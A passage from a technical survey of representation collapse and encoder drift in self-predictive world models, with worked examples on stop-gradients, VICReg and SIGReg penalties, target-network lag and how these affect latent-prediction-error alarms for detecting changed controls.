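1. P is optimal, so the gradient with respect to P is zero: ΦᵀG = 0.
2. The encoder follows the semi-gradient: dΦ/dt = −GPᵀ.
3. Multiplying by Φᵀ gives Φᵀ(dΦ/dt) = −(ΦᵀG)Pᵀ = 0.
4. Therefore d(ΦᵀΦ)/dt = (dΦ/dt)ᵀΦ + Φᵀ(dΦ/dt) = 0.

The first line is the familiar regression result that the errors of the best linear fit are uncorrelated with the inputs. Only these errors move the encoder, so each column in the table moves at right angles to every column, including itself. Moving a vector at right angles to itself changes its direction but not its length.

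Both conditions are necessary in practice. Tang and colleagues generated 100 random decision processes, trained two-column encoders whose columns started perpendicular, and tracked the cosine similarity between the columns. With an optimal predictor and a stop-gradient on the target, the similarity stayed close to 0. It rose when they let gradients flow into the target. It also rose when they kept the stop-gradient but added random noise to the predictor at each step, and more noise produced more collapse.

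Larger learning rates did too. If the encoder takes a step of size η in direction D, then ΦᵀΦ changes by η²DᵀD, because the terms linear in η cancel. This change is negligible for tiny steps but adds up over large ones. It cannot shorten the columns of Φ, but it can tilt them toward each other.

### What the theorem leaves open

Under the theorem, training preserves inner products, but a latent can have a large inner product with itself without varying at all. Suppose a robot moves between two rooms, staying where it is with probability 0.9 at each step, and its latent is a single number that starts as 1 in room A and 0 in room B. The best predictor multiplies by 0.9, and the average error is 0.095. Tang and colleagues analyse these transition probabilities, and their results imply that training moves both latents to 0.71. The error is then zero and the sum of squares is still 1, as the theorem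 requires, but the representation has collapsed completely because both rooms have the same latent.

With more than one column, at most one direction in the latent can be constant, because a second constant column would be parallel to the first. An encoder that starts with k independent columns therefore keeps at least k − 1 directions of variation, so the theorem rules out complete collapse for latents of two or more numbers.

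The two rooms also show drift. The latent of room A fell from 1 to 0.71 although nothing about the room had changed. The theorem fixes the lengths of the columns and the angles between them, but all of them can still turn together, which gives the same observation a new latent. On the line, encoders with w = 1 and w = −1 have the same inner products but latents of opposite sign. Conserving ΦᵀΦ therefore prevents collapse but not drift. The proof doesn't use the rule of the world, so it still holds if the rule changes halfway through training, provided the predictor adjusts at once.

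Tang and colleagues also showed that the encoder keeps turning toward the features of the state that are easiest to predict one step ahead, provided that the transitions are symmetric, the agent visits all states equally often, and the columns start perpendicular with length 1. These features are the eigenvectors of the transition matrix whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value. Training can get stuck before it reaches them, but the error falls as long as the encoder is moving toward them. So even in this idealised model, where the latents can't shrink, the error can fall because the encoder has replaced one feature with a more predictable one. For an alarm, the theorem rules out vanishing latents as the cause of a low error, but it doesn't guarantee which features the latents hold.

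### Stop-gradients in deep networks

Deep networks break most of the theorem's conditions. In a table, each state's latent changes independently, but in a network all observations share the same weights, so an update for one changes the latents of others. A trained predictor is never exactly optimal, and real learning rates are not infinitesimal. Most agents also train the encoder on rewards at the same time, which moves it in directions the proof does not cover.

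In *Bridging State and History Representations*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) proved a similar result with fewer restrictions. Their result allows predictors that take the action into account, encoders that read several recent observations, and targets from a slowly updated copy of the encoder. It still requires the encoder and predictor to be linear and the prediction loss to be the only loss.

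They then measured deep networks on four simulated control tasks. The latents had 50 dimensions, and the encoders started with a rank of 50, meaning that the latents varied in every available direction. When gradients flowed into the target, the rank collapsed and the agents earned less reward. The rank fell further on tasks with larger observations. With a stop-gradient, it fell much less. On 20 small grid-world tasks with rare rewards, using the current encoder as the target with a stop-gradient reduced the loss of rank but did not prevent it. Encoders with slowly updated targets kept their rank.

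In a noisy world, a stop-gradient also makes the error easier to interpret. The average squared error is the squared gap between the forecast and the average next latent, plus the variance of the next latent around that average. No predictor can reduce the variance, but an encoder can, by dropping whatever is hard to predict, and gradients through the target push it to do so. With a stop-gradient, training can settle where the forecast equals the average next latent, which Ni and colleagues show is not guaranteed when gradients flow through both branches. At such a point, the baseline error measures how unpredictable the latent's contents are, and an operator can set a threshold above it.

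### The ratio of drive to decay

Tang and colleagues consider an encoder that starts with varied latents. *Drive vs. Decay* instead considers latents that start close to zero, and works out whether training pulls them away from collapse or back into it. Its model is a linear JEPA. The encoder receives an input with some parts hidden, and a slowly updated copy of the encoder computes the target from the full input.

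The calculation is easiest with a single number of each kind. Let w be the encoder's weight and p the predictor's weight, which stays fixed for now. Let s be the average square of the visible input, and r the average product of the visible and full inputs. If the copy keeps up with the encoder, then

dw/dt = (p r − p² s) w

The term p r is the *drive*, which makes the latents grow, and p² s is the *decay*, which shrinks them. Their ratio is

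μ = p r / (p² s) = r / (p s)

The latents grow away from zero if μ is above 1 and collapse if it is below 1. With r = s = 1, a predictor that halves its input has μ = 2, and one that doubles it has μ = 0.5. The doubling predictor overshoots the target, and since the stop-gradient prevents the encoder from raising the target, the encoder can only reduce the error by shrinking its output.

With many dimensions, each pairing of a direction in the data with a direction in the predictor has its own ratio. The number of directions with a ratio above 1 limits how many directions the latents can grow along. How quickly the copy follows the encoder affects the speed of growth or collapse but, in this linear model, not which of them happens. This does not fit well with the grid-world results of Ni and colleagues, where slow targets preserved rank better. The most likely explanation is that the linear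 theory does not cover deep networks with moving predictors.

The test covered more than 800 configurations of a JEPA with linear encoders on three tabular datasets, varying the predictor's starting scale and the share of the input left visible. The correlation between the predicted number of growing directions and the effective rank of the trained latents was about 0.91 and 0.90 on two datasets and 0.62 on the third. The table shows average results for configurations that left most of the input visible.

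| Starting scale of the predictor | Effective rank after training | Final loss | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16.3 | 0.098 | 0.872 |
| Medium | 14.3 | 0.069 | 0.789 |
| High | 5.9 | 0.031 | 0.586 |

The median ratio at the start of training was 1.76 at the low scale and 0.53 at the high scale. Ranking the models by final loss again gives the reverse of the correct order.

The threshold of 1 is less exact for larger networks. In one group of transformer runs, the median starting ratio was only 0.21, yet the effective rank rose from 7.7 to 17.1 during training. The theory still led to a useful predictor design, which starts out passing its input through almost unchanged. In short training runs on ImageNet, this design raised accuracy from 25.2% to 31.7%. When the new predictor was frozen at its starting values, the latents collapsed and the whole gain disappeared. The BYOL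 and SimSiam experiments also found that the predictor has to learn. A ratio above 1 predicts that latents will start to vary, but it doesn't limit what happens later in training, so it gives an operator no assurance about the error of a deployed model.

### Losses that keep the latents spread out

Instead of relying on how training unfolds, a designer can add a penalty for collapsed latents. A widely used version is VICReg, which Song, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *R2R2*, adapt to agents that learn from rewards. It adds two terms to the prediction loss. For latents with d numbers, where sⱼ is the standard deviation of the j-th number over a batch of observations and Cᵢⱼ is the covariance of numbers i and j,

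variance term = (1/d) Σⱼ max(0, v − sⱼ)

covariance term = (1/d) Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ²

The variance term penalises any number whose standard deviation is below a threshold v, which counteracts complete collapse. The covariance term penalises numbers that repeat each other, which counteracts dimensional collapse. The table shows both terms, with v = 1, for encoders for the agent on the plane. As before, x, y and the wall's brightness u are uncorrelated and have variance 1.

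| Latent | Variance term | Covariance term |
|---|---|---|
| (x, y) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.1x, 0.1y) | 0.9 | 0 |
| (x, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| (x + y, x + y) | 0 | 4 |
| (y, −x) | 0 | 0 |
| (x, u) | 0 | 0 |

The shrunken, incomplete and repetitive latents all incur a penalty. The latent (y, −x) rightly incurs none, because it holds the same information as (x, y). But an encoder's latent could rotate gradually from (x, y) to (y, −x) during training without increasing either term, so VICReg permits drift just as the stop-gradient does. The latent (x, u), the replacement that Qiao and colleagues warned about, also incurs no penalty, although it has lost y completely.

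Song and colleagues object to how VICReg's covariance term subtracts the average latent first. They argue that this discards something important, because a column that is the same for every state is always an eigenvector of the transition matrix, with the largest possible eigenvalue, 1. Their version keeps the average. Across 11 simulated control tasks, it raised one standard agent's score by about 22% when the agent reused each experience many times. But the constant part of a latent can't help an alarm detect a change, because it is the same before and after every action.

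LeWorldModel (Maes and colleagues) uses a different penalty, the Sketched-Isotropic-Gaussian Regularizer (SIGReg), which compares the distribution of the latents with a Gaussian that has the same spread in every direction. Comparing distributions in 192 dimensions is difficult, so SIGReg projects the latents onto 1,024 random directions, measures how far each one-dimensional projection is from a Gaussian, and averages the results. This works because two distributions that match along every direction are identical. The penalty has a weight of 0.1 in the total loss, and LeWorldModel uses neither a stop-gradient nor a target network.

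A penalty on low spread can make a stop-gradient unnecessary. In the line example, suppose the positions have variance 1 and gradients flow through both branches, which earlier reduced w from 1 to 0.5. With VICReg's variance term added, w still falls at first, but the penalty then raises it until the latent's standard deviation is 1 again, and training ends at w = c = 1.

When the SIGReg penalty is near its minimum, the latent has a variance of about 1 in every direction, which gives the prediction error a fixed scale. In LeWorldModel, always predicting the average latent would give a squared error of about 192, or 1 for each number in the latent, and an operator can compare other errors with that baseline. VICReg sets only a minimum spread, so it prevents the latents from shrinking but not from growing. Both guarantees hold only where the designer applies the penalty, as Sun and colleagues'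 LeWorldModel runs showed, and only to the extent that training reduces it. SIGReg does not prevent drift either, because the bell-shaped distribution it favors has equal spread in all directions and looks the same after any rotation.

### Grounding in observations and rewards

The remaining approach is to train the latents to predict something that the encoder does not produce, such as the observation itself. This can be done with a *decoder*, a network that turns a latent back into an observation. If every latent is the same, the decoder's output is the same too, and its average squared error cannot be lower than the variance of the observations. If the error is lower than that, the latents must vary.

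In *Re-JEPA*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) turn this argument into a formal bound for a model that tracks hand movements from the electrical activity of muscles. They use how much independent signals differ to compute the lowest reconstruction error that a completely collapsed latent could achieve. Any error below that bound rules out complete collapse, provided the decoder has no other access to the signal. Otherwise, it could reconstruct well while ignoring the latent. An error below the bound does not rule out dimensional collapse, because a latent that holds only part of the signal can also achieve it. Adding reconstruction to latent prediction cut the error in estimated joint angles by 5% to 8%, depending on whether the users and movements were new to the model.

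Liu and colleagues built an agent that predicts both the next latent and the next image, and measured what each kind of prediction contributes. Across 28 simulated control tasks, the full agent scored an average of 626 out of 1,000, compared with 615 without image prediction and 608 without latent prediction. They also froze the trained networks and used linear probes to recover the positions and movements of the simulated body. The probes were generally better at recovering the *next* state from the current latent and action when the agent was trained with image prediction alone, and tended to be better at recovering the current state when it was trained with latent prediction alone. This is modest evidence for grounding an alarm for changed controls in images, because such an alarm depends on how actions lead to next states.

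Reconstruction, however, brings back the irrelevant detail that latent prediction was supposed to leave out. Ni and colleagues added 16 to 256 dimensions of pure noise to the observations in their control tasks. As the noise grew, agents that predicted observations got worse much faster than agents that predicted latents. On the grid-world tasks, where observations were clean and predictable, predicting observations worked better. Reconstruction also weights information by how much of the observation it affects. An object that fills 1% of the image can change only about 1% of the pixels, so an encoder can drop it with little effect on the loss, even if the robot is supposed to be holding it.

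Rewards ground the latent more selectively. Ni and colleagues note that requiring the latent to predict reward as well can rule out a constant latent. Agents that learn values may get this without a separate reward predictor. Let Q(z, a) be the total future reward expected after taking action a in latent state z and acting optimally from then on, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ at each step. If the latent gives Q correctly and also predicts the next latent z', then the immediate reward follows from the two:

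reward = Q(z, a) − γ · average of maxₐ' Q(z', a')

So the latent must distinguish any two situations in which the same action earns different expected rewards. When rewards are rare, this requirement constrains the latent only weakly during training, and in the grid-world tasks, the latent representation of an agent trained on rewards alone lost rank.

Training to predict reward also preserves only the information that affects the reward. If the agent on the plane earns a reward equal to x, the latent (x, 0) is enough to predict every reward and every next latent, so neither loss trains the encoder to keep y. As before, reversing the control for y leaves the prediction error in this latent at zero, and it doesn't change the reward either.

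## Encoder drift and target networks

A stop-gradient or a penalty on low spread can keep the latents varied, but neither keeps them the same. As an encoder trains, the latent it gives to any particular camera frame changes. This change is *encoder drift*. To measure it, an operator stores a fixed set of observations o₁, …, o_N and runs them through two checkpoints, which are copies of the encoder saved at different times. If E₁ is the earlier checkpoint and E₂ the later one,

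drift = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖E₂(oᵢ) − E₁(oᵢ)‖²

Both checkpoints receive the same observations, so changes in the world between the two checkpoints can't affect the result. The result still depends on which observations are in the set. If the operator recorded every frame on a level floor, the comparison can't detect a change in how the encoder represents tilt.

### Rescaling, rotation and change of content

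In a *rescaling*, the encoder multiplies every latent by the same number, which changes the error even if the predictor adjusts. If the agent on the plane has latent (x, y) and an uneven floor adds noise of variance 0.01 to each coordinate, the average error is 0.02. If the latent becomes (2x, 2y), the average error rises to 0.08, although the floor and the controls have not changed. An operator with a fixed threshold could mistake the increase for a fault.

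In a *rotation*, all the latents turn together, so the distances between them stay the same, and so does their spread, which is why the defences against collapse permit it. Let the matrix R describe the rotation, so that the new encoder gives R E(o) instead of E(o). A predictor that has kept up turns its input back, makes the old forecast, and turns the result forward again. Then

new error = ‖R f(E(o), a) − R E(o')‖² = ‖f(E(o), a) − E(o')‖² = old error

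because rotating a vector doesn't change its length. Drift can therefore be large while the error stays exactly the same.

The error rises if the predictor has not kept up with the encoder. Suppose the encoder rotates (x, y) by an angle θ while the predictor keeps adding (a, b) in the old directions. Ignoring the floor noise, the error is 4(1 − cos θ), which is 0.06 at 10 degrees and 4 at 90 degrees. Reversing one of the two controls also gives an error of 4, so an encoder that rotates faster than its predictor can follow could set off a false alarm.

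A *change of content* occurs when the encoder starts or stops representing some feature of the world. Suppose the encoder again replaces y with the wall's brightness u, changing the latent from (x, y) to (x, u). The average error falls from 0.02 to 0.01, as if the model had improved, but the alarm can no longer detect a reversal of b.

### Measuring drift with the rotation removed

The drift formula gives a high value for a harmless rotation. *Procrustes analysis* removes the rotation first. *Geometric Stability* (2026) gives the calculation:

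1. Put the latents of the stored observations into two tables, X for one checkpoint and Y for the other, with one row per observation.
2. Subtract the average of each column, then divide each table by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This removes any shift and any uniform rescaling.
3. Compute the matrix YᵀX and its singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ. The rotation or reflection that brings Y closest to X is R = UVᵀ.
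4. Apply R to Y and measure the difference that remains.

After the second step, the squared entries of each table add up to 1. The squared difference that remains is then 2 − 2s, where s is the sum of the singular values in Σ. Half of this gives a convenient scale:

residual drift = ½ ‖X − YR‖² = 1 − s

It is 0 if the latents have only shifted, rotated or changed scale, and 1 if the old and new latents are uncorrelated. The table compares the original encoder, (x, y), with four new encoders, each with a predictor that has fully adjusted. The original encoder's error is 0.02 normally and 4.02 after a reversal of b.

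| New latent | Drift | Residual drift | Normal error | Error after reversing b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2x, 2y) | 2 | 0 | 0.08 | 16.08 |
| (y, −x) | 4 | 0 | 0.02 | 4.02 |
| (x, 0.1y) | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| (x, u) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The rotated latent has drifted furthest and works as well for an alarm as the original. The latent (x, 0.1y) has drifted least, but its response to the reversal is about 80 times smaller.

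Dividing the error by the variance of the latents, as Scardecchia and Yang do, corrects for uniform rescaling, so the error after the reversal becomes 2.01 for both (x, y) and (2x, 2y). For (x, 0.1y) it is still only 0.05, because x accounts for nearly all of the variance.

Residual drift also gives little weight to features with low variance. If the latent changes from (3x, y) to (3x, u), the residual drift is only 0.1, even though y has disappeared. *The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) found a similar weakness in centred kernel alignment (CKA), a widely used measure of similarity between representations. Raju compared 23 language models before and after training to follow instructions. The representations changed by 12.9% on average according to CKA, but by 25.1% according to a measure based on the rank order of distances between prompts. For the Llama models, the figures were 6.5% and 34.0%.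 Raju argues that the measures differ because CKA mostly reflects the few directions with the most variance. Rotation can't explain the gap, since it leaves the distances between prompts unchanged.

Procrustes analysis has the opposite problem. When Raju made small modifications that reduced a model's accuracy by less than 1%, Procrustes distance signalled drift in 38.7% of cases, compared with 6.5% for the distance-based measure. Raju counts these as false alarms, which is fair if only accuracy on that task matters, but a monitor may depend on features that the task does not use.

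Researchers disagree about whether rotation should count as drift. *Representation Integrity in Temporal Graph Learning Methods* (2025) removes rotation before comparing successive models, on the grounds that an arbitrary rotation does not change meaning. Raju considers it a drawback that CKA and Procrustes analysis ignore rotation. For an alarm, whether rotation should count depends on whether the predictor has adapted to it, so it makes sense to measure drift both with and without rotation.

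Linear probes can then show whether a particular feature has survived. Suppose an operator fitted a probe for y to the original encoder. On the rotated latent (y, −x), the old probe estimates y as −x and scores R² = −1, which is worse than always predicting the mean, while a newly fitted probe scores 1. On (x, u), the old probe also scores −1, but a new one scores 0 because the latent no longer contains y.

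### Burda and colleagues on changing features

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, gave an early account of how drift affects latent prediction error. They trained agents whose only reward was this error, so the agents sought out whatever they could not yet predict. The reward for the same experience changed over time, and they attributed this non-stationarity to two sources. The predictor learns, so new things become familiar, which is how curiosity is supposed to work. The encoder's features also change during training, and Burda and colleagues recommended minimizing this change.

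They wanted features to be stable, compact (few numbers, with irrelevant detail removed) and sufficient (containing everything important). They rated four options:

| Features | Stable | Compact | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Yes | No | Yes |
| Random features | Yes | Maybe | Maybe |
| Inverse-dynamics features | No | Yes | Maybe |
| Autoencoder features | No | Yes | Yes |

Random features come from a network whose random starting weights are never trained. An inverse-dynamics encoder learns to identify the action that led from one observation to the next, so it tends to represent what the agent can control. The variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress images so that a decoder can reconstruct them. None of the four has all three properties. Training an encoder in advance and freezing it would make it stable, but Burda and colleagues pointed out that the training images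 would be unrepresentative, because an agent that acts at random sees little beyond its starting point.

Burda and colleagues tested the agents on 48 Atari games and measured exploration by game score, which the agents never received as a reward. Agents that predicted pixels did badly in every game. Agents with frozen random features outscored an agent acting at random in 70% of the games, and agents with inverse-dynamics features did so in 75%. Compared directly, the inverse-dynamics features beat the random features in only 55% of the games, even though the random network was never trained. Burda and colleagues suggest that the random features did well partly because they gave the predictor a fixed target to learn.

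The learned features did better when the scenery changed. Burda and colleagues trained agents on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* and then on other levels. The earlier training helped agents with either kind of feature on a level with the same daytime colours, but it helped only those with inverse-dynamics features on a night-time level. Game scores measure exploration rather than fault detection, but anyone designing an alarm faces the same choice between features that stay fixed and features that represent the right things.

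### Drift in later world models

Later researchers found that drift affects more than the reward. *VIGOR* (2026) describes an agent whose predictor, value estimates and planner share one encoder. The planner forecasts several steps ahead by feeding each forecast back into the predictor, so an inconsistency in the encoder carries through the whole sequence. To counter this, the training loss penalises the distance between the latents of a mildly altered and a strongly altered copy of the same frame. The penalty keeps the two latents consistent with each other, but it would not prevent them from rotating together during training.

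Drift also makes stored latents obsolete. The agent in *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) learns a series of tasks and keeps an archive of earlier behaviours, organised by latent. After each task it updates the encoder, recalculates the normalisation and re-encodes the whole archive. An operator who has stored baseline latents for an alarm would also have to re-encode them after each encoder update, which requires the original observations.

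Another approach describes each observation by how its latent compares with the latents of fixed *anchor* observations. If the encoder rotates, the anchors' latents rotate too. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) re-encodes the anchors at every training step and compares new observations with a running average of the anchors' latents, so the coordinates change gradually.

*JEPA-TTT* (2026), which adapts world models to changed physics, warns against comparing raw latent errors across tasks whose latent spaces were trained separately. The same caution applies to comparing errors from two checkpoints of one drifting encoder.

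### The moving-average update

The most common way to steady the targets during training is a target network. Recent agents still use one, including the agent in *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026), which learns from a continuous stream of experience. After each training update, the program moves every weight of this slow copy of the encoder a small part of the way toward the matching weight of the live encoder. With θ for the live weights, ξ for the copy's weights and τ for the rate,

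ξ ← τ ξ + (1 − τ) θ

At τ = 0.99, the copy keeps 99% of its old value and takes 1% from the live encoder.

Suppose the live encoder's weights change suddenly and then stay fixed. Each update multiplies the gap between the two networks by τ, so a fraction τⁿ of it remains after n updates. The *time constant*, −1/ln τ, is the number of updates after which about 37% of the gap remains. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Models* (2024) instead uses the half-life, −ln 2/ln τ, after which half remains.

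| Rate τ | Time constant (updates) | Half-life (updates) | Updates until 1% remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 6.6 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 69 | 458 |
| 0.996 | 249.5 | 173 | 1,149 |
| 0.999 | 999.5 | 693 | 4,603 |

A target network at 0.99 therefore delays the effect of a lasting change in the encoder by roughly 100 updates, and after about 460 it reflects the change almost completely. The same happens when the change makes a reversed control look normal.

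If the live encoder drifts steadily, the target network eventually drifts just as fast. *LoopRPT* (2026) shows that the target network's lag is a weighted sum of the live network's recent updates, with weights that shrink by a factor of τ for each step into the past. If every update shifts the live parameters by the same amount v, the lag at τ = 0.99 grows toward 99v, and the target network's own movement approaches v per update. Random jitter mostly cancels out. If the live parameters fluctuate independently around a fixed value, the target network's fluctuations are only about 7% as large at the same τ.

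The delay is measured in updates rather than seconds. An agent that makes ten updates a second gets through a delay of 100 updates in ten seconds, which may be less time than an operator needs to notice a problem. The amount of data in each update also matters. Busbridge, Ramapuram and colleagues (2023) showed in *How to Scale Your EMA* that if each update uses κ times as much data, replacing τ with τ^κ keeps training on nearly the same course. With eight times the data, a τ of 0.99 becomes 0.923.

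Published rates also follow different conventions. In *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025), the rate is the weight on the live encoder, so a value of 0.99 moves the copy 99% of the way to the live encoder at every update, and the copy hardly lags.

### How quickly the targets should change

*Bootstrap your own latent* compared several rates for its image encoder. ImageNet accuracy was 68.4% at a starting rate of 0.9, 72.5% at 0.99 and 69.8% at 0.999, but only 18.8% with a random target network that never changed. In the main experiments, the rate rose from 0.996 to 1 during training, so the target network had stopped changing by the end. An agent that has to keep learning new features from its own targets can't follow that schedule indefinitely, because at a rate of 1 the target network no longer takes anything from the live encoder.

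The random target did badly because it was random, not just because it was fixed. *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable* (2026) took a target encoder from a finished training run, froze it, and trained new image encoders to predict its latents. Their accuracy was 67.3% with one way of masking the image and 68.8% with another, compared with 42.1% and 61.2% with moving targets. Both new encoders also did better than the frozen one, which scored 61.4%.

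The choice matters little in some settings. *HEPA* (2026) compared a target network at 0.99 with targets from the live encoder plus a penalty against collapse. The live encoder did better on six of 12 time-series datasets and the target network on four, with two ties. In such settings, a designer has some freedom to choose targets that make the error easier to interpret.

One option is to change the targets in discrete steps. *Learning Macroscopic Dynamics without Reconstructing Microscopic States* (2026) keeps the target encoder fixed while the live encoder trains for one pass through the data. It then replaces the target encoder with the newly trained one and trains only the predictor, so that the forecasts fit the new coordinates. This separate step helps because a sudden change of target can leave the predictor far from optimal, a risk that *Bootstrap your own latent* also mentions. The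 baseline error in such a system would shift at every replacement, but an operator monitoring it would know when each shift occurs and could recalibrate then.

### Error from a lagging target

While the target network lags behind, the two encoders give different latents for the same observation, and the difference enters the error. Write E for the live encoder and Ē for the target network. Then

forecast − target = [f(E(o), a) − E(o')] + [E(o') − Ē(o')]

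The first bracket is the forecast's error measured with the live encoder. The second is the difference between the encoders' outputs for the new observation, which does not depend on the forecast. Squaring the sum produces a cross term, so this difference can lower the squared error as well as raise it.

In the example on the line, let the target network multiply positions by w̄ while the live encoder multiplies them by w. The forecast is w x + c a and the target is w̄(x + a), so

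error = ((w − w̄) x + (c − w̄) a)²

The position no longer cancels out of the error. Suppose the live model has grown from w = c = 1 to w = c = 1.1, while the target network is still at 1. The live model has no error when measured against its own encoder. Against the target network, with an action of +1, the error is 0.01 at position 0 but 1.21 at position 10, which would set off an alarm with a threshold of 1. If w and c stay at 1.1, the error at position 10 falls to 0.16 after 100 updates at τ = 0.99, and to about 0.0001 after 460. An operator would see an apparent fault that occurred only far from the centre of the line and then went away without any repair.

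In deep networks, the two encoders can differ by much more than a scale factor, because averaging the weights of two networks does not average their latents. In *CF-JEPA*, Lee and Sim (2026) trained models on time series and compared the live encoder with the target network from the same run. Averaged over ten datasets, it took 74.9 directions to cover 90% of the variance in the live encoder's latents and 10.3 for the target network's. The target network's latents also changed more smoothly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98 between neighbouring time steps, compared with 0.86 for the live encoder.

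The difference affected anomaly detection. Lee and Sim scored each moment by its distance from similar moments in latent space, and reported an F1 score of 0.50 with the target network and 0.39 with the live encoder. F1 combines the share of anomalies found with the share of alarms that were correct. Latent distance is a different signal from prediction error, but the result shows that an operator can't treat the two encoders as interchangeable.

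### BYOL-Explore

*BYOL-Explore* (Guo, Thakoor and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that uses this kind of error to guide exploration. The agent predicts the latents of future observations, up to 8 steps ahead in Atari games and 10 in a set of three-dimensional tasks. A target network with a rate of 0.99 supplies the targets. The agent earns a reward for reaching observations that its earlier predictions got wrong, in addition to any reward from the game.

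On the ten Atari games that are hardest to explore, the agent's average score was 93.6, where 100 means it at least matched humans on every game. When Guo and colleagues replaced the moving target with a fixed random network, the score fell to 6.8. On the three-dimensional tasks, it fell from 69.9 to 19.9. The fixed target did equally well on one task that mostly required moving around, but failed on most tasks that involved using objects.

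Guo and colleagues explain the benefit of moving targets as a cycle. At first, the live encoder learns to predict random features, which requires some useful information about the world. The target network gradually takes in that information, and predicting the improved targets then teaches the live encoder more. In this account, the agent learns what to represent through drift, so stopping the drift early would also stop the improvement.

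The agent normalises its error in several ways, each of which would affect an alarm. It first scales every forecast and target to length 1, so the squared distance between them depends only on the angle. Uniformly rescaling the latents then doesn't change the error, but whatever their length represented is lost. On the line, the latent is a single number, so only its sign remains. After the controls are reversed, a forecast of 6 and an outcome of 4 both become 1, and the error is zero.

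The agent then divides the error by a running estimate of its standard deviation, subtracts a running average of the result, and sets negative values to zero. Suppose the error alternates between 0 and 2, so its average and standard deviation are both 1. The rewards then alternate between 0 and 1. If a fault makes the error alternate between 0 and 8, the higher reward jumps at first to 8/1 − 1 = 7. Once the running estimates have adjusted, the standard deviation is 4 and the average of the scaled errors is again 1, so the higher reward returns to 8/4 − 1 = 1. With the rate of 0.99 that Guo and colleagues use for these estimates, most of the adjustment takes a few hundred batches. This scaling suits curiosity-driven exploration, which needs a steady supply of reward, but an alarm that used it would stop signaling a persistent fault.

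The normalised error can also stay high for reasons unrelated to drift or faults. In *Curiosity in Hindsight*, Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2023) point out that if outcomes are partly random, the error doesn't fall to zero however much the agent learns, so the agent may keep returning to the noise. Burda and colleagues had demonstrated this by adding a television to a maze and an action that changed the channel at random. Their agents took far longer to learn the way to the goal.

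## How a training encoder absorbs a change

Suppose an operator is watching the latent prediction error of an agent that keeps training after deployment. The error jumps one morning and returns to its old level by the afternoon. This doesn't show that something in the world changed and the model then learned the new rule, and the agent on the line illustrates why.

### Three ways back to zero

After the controls reverse, the error is (w + c)², which is 4 for the original model with w = c = 1. Further training lowers the error by changing w, c or both, and it reaches zero whenever c = −w. The table shows three such outcomes for an agent at position 5 that takes the action +1 and now arrives at 4.

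| Ending | w | c | Latent at 5 | Forecast | Target at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 1 | −1 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Absorption | −1 | 1 | −5 | −4 | −4 |
| Collapse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the predictor has learned the new rule and now subtracts the action. The second row shows *absorption*. The predictor is the same as before the fault and still adds one unit for an action of +1, but the encoder has reversed the direction of the latent, so a move to the left raises it and the old rule fits again. In the third row, the model's predictions are always correct but carry no information.

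All three errors are exactly zero. Absorption also loses no information, because changing the latent's sign recovers the position. A probe fitted to the new latents would therefore score a perfect 1.

### What decides the ending

If gradients flow through both branches, the outcome depends on how fast the two parts learn. The derivative of (w + c)² is 2(w + c) for w and the same for c, so training pushes both numbers down together. Let r be the encoder's learning rate divided by the predictor's. By the time c has fallen by some amount k, w has fallen by rk. The sum w + c starts at 2 and has to reach zero, so

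k + rk = 2, which gives k = 2/(1 + r)

and training from (1, 1) ends at

w = 1 − rk = (1 − r)/(1 + r) and c = −w

The last column of the table shows the error the finished model would give if the controls later went back to normal, which is (w − c)² = 4w².

| r | Final w | Final c | Error at the next reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (frozen encoder) | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| 0.02 | 0.96 | −0.96 | 3.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0.44 |
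| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 10 | −0.82 | 0.82 | 2.68 |
| Very large | −1 | 1 | 4 |

Only the extreme values of r are pure cases. At r = 0.5 the predictor has the right sign, so the model has in a sense learned the new rule, but the latent has shrunk to a third of its size and the next fault will produce an error one-ninth as large. Equal learning rates lead to complete collapse, though they might look like the neutral choice.

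The error curve doesn't reveal which row applies. Each update multiplies w + c by a factor that depends only on the sum of the two learning rates, so two runs with the same sum have identical errors at every step, whatever r is. (How quickly the error vanishes is a separate matter, and it decides whether an alarm goes off at all.)

A penalty on low spread prevents collapse and removes the intermediate endings. Suppose the positions have variance 1 and the loss includes a weak version of VICReg's variance term, with its threshold at 1. If r is 1 or less, w stays positive and the penalty pushes it back up to 1, so training ends in learning. If r is well above 1, w passes through zero and the penalty then pushes it down to −1, which completes the absorption.

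With one number per latent, w can only get from 1 to −1 by passing through zero, where the penalty opposes it. A larger latent can avoid this by rotating. Suppose the agent on the plane, with latent (x, y), has both controls reversed. If the encoder turns its latents by an angle θ while the predictor stays fixed, the error is 4(1 + cos θ), which falls from 8 at the start to 4 at 90 degrees and 0 at 180. The spread of the latents is the same at every angle, so no penalty on spread resists the turn. Reversing only one control calls for a mirror image, which turning within the plane can't produce. But if the latent has a third, unused number, the encoder can rotate y through that extra dimension until its sign is reversed. Training won't necessarily turn the latents this way, because the slope of the error is zero at θ = 0, so some small disturbance has to start the turn, and the predictor is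 also learning in the meantime.

### With a stop-gradient

With a stop-gradient, the error's gradient reaches the encoder only through the predictor's input, w x. After the reversal, the average gradient for w is 2(w + c) times the average of a·x. If the actions are independent of the position and the positions are centred on zero, that average is zero, so the encoder stays at w = 1. Meanwhile c falls to −1, and the model learns the new rule.

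If the actions depend on the position, the encoder moves. Write m for the average of a·x and suppose that it stays constant during training. The same calculation as before gives

w = (1 − r m)/(1 + r m) and c = −w

as long as r m is greater than −1.

| Average of a·x | Final w, equal learning rates | Final w, predictor ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3 | 1.11 |
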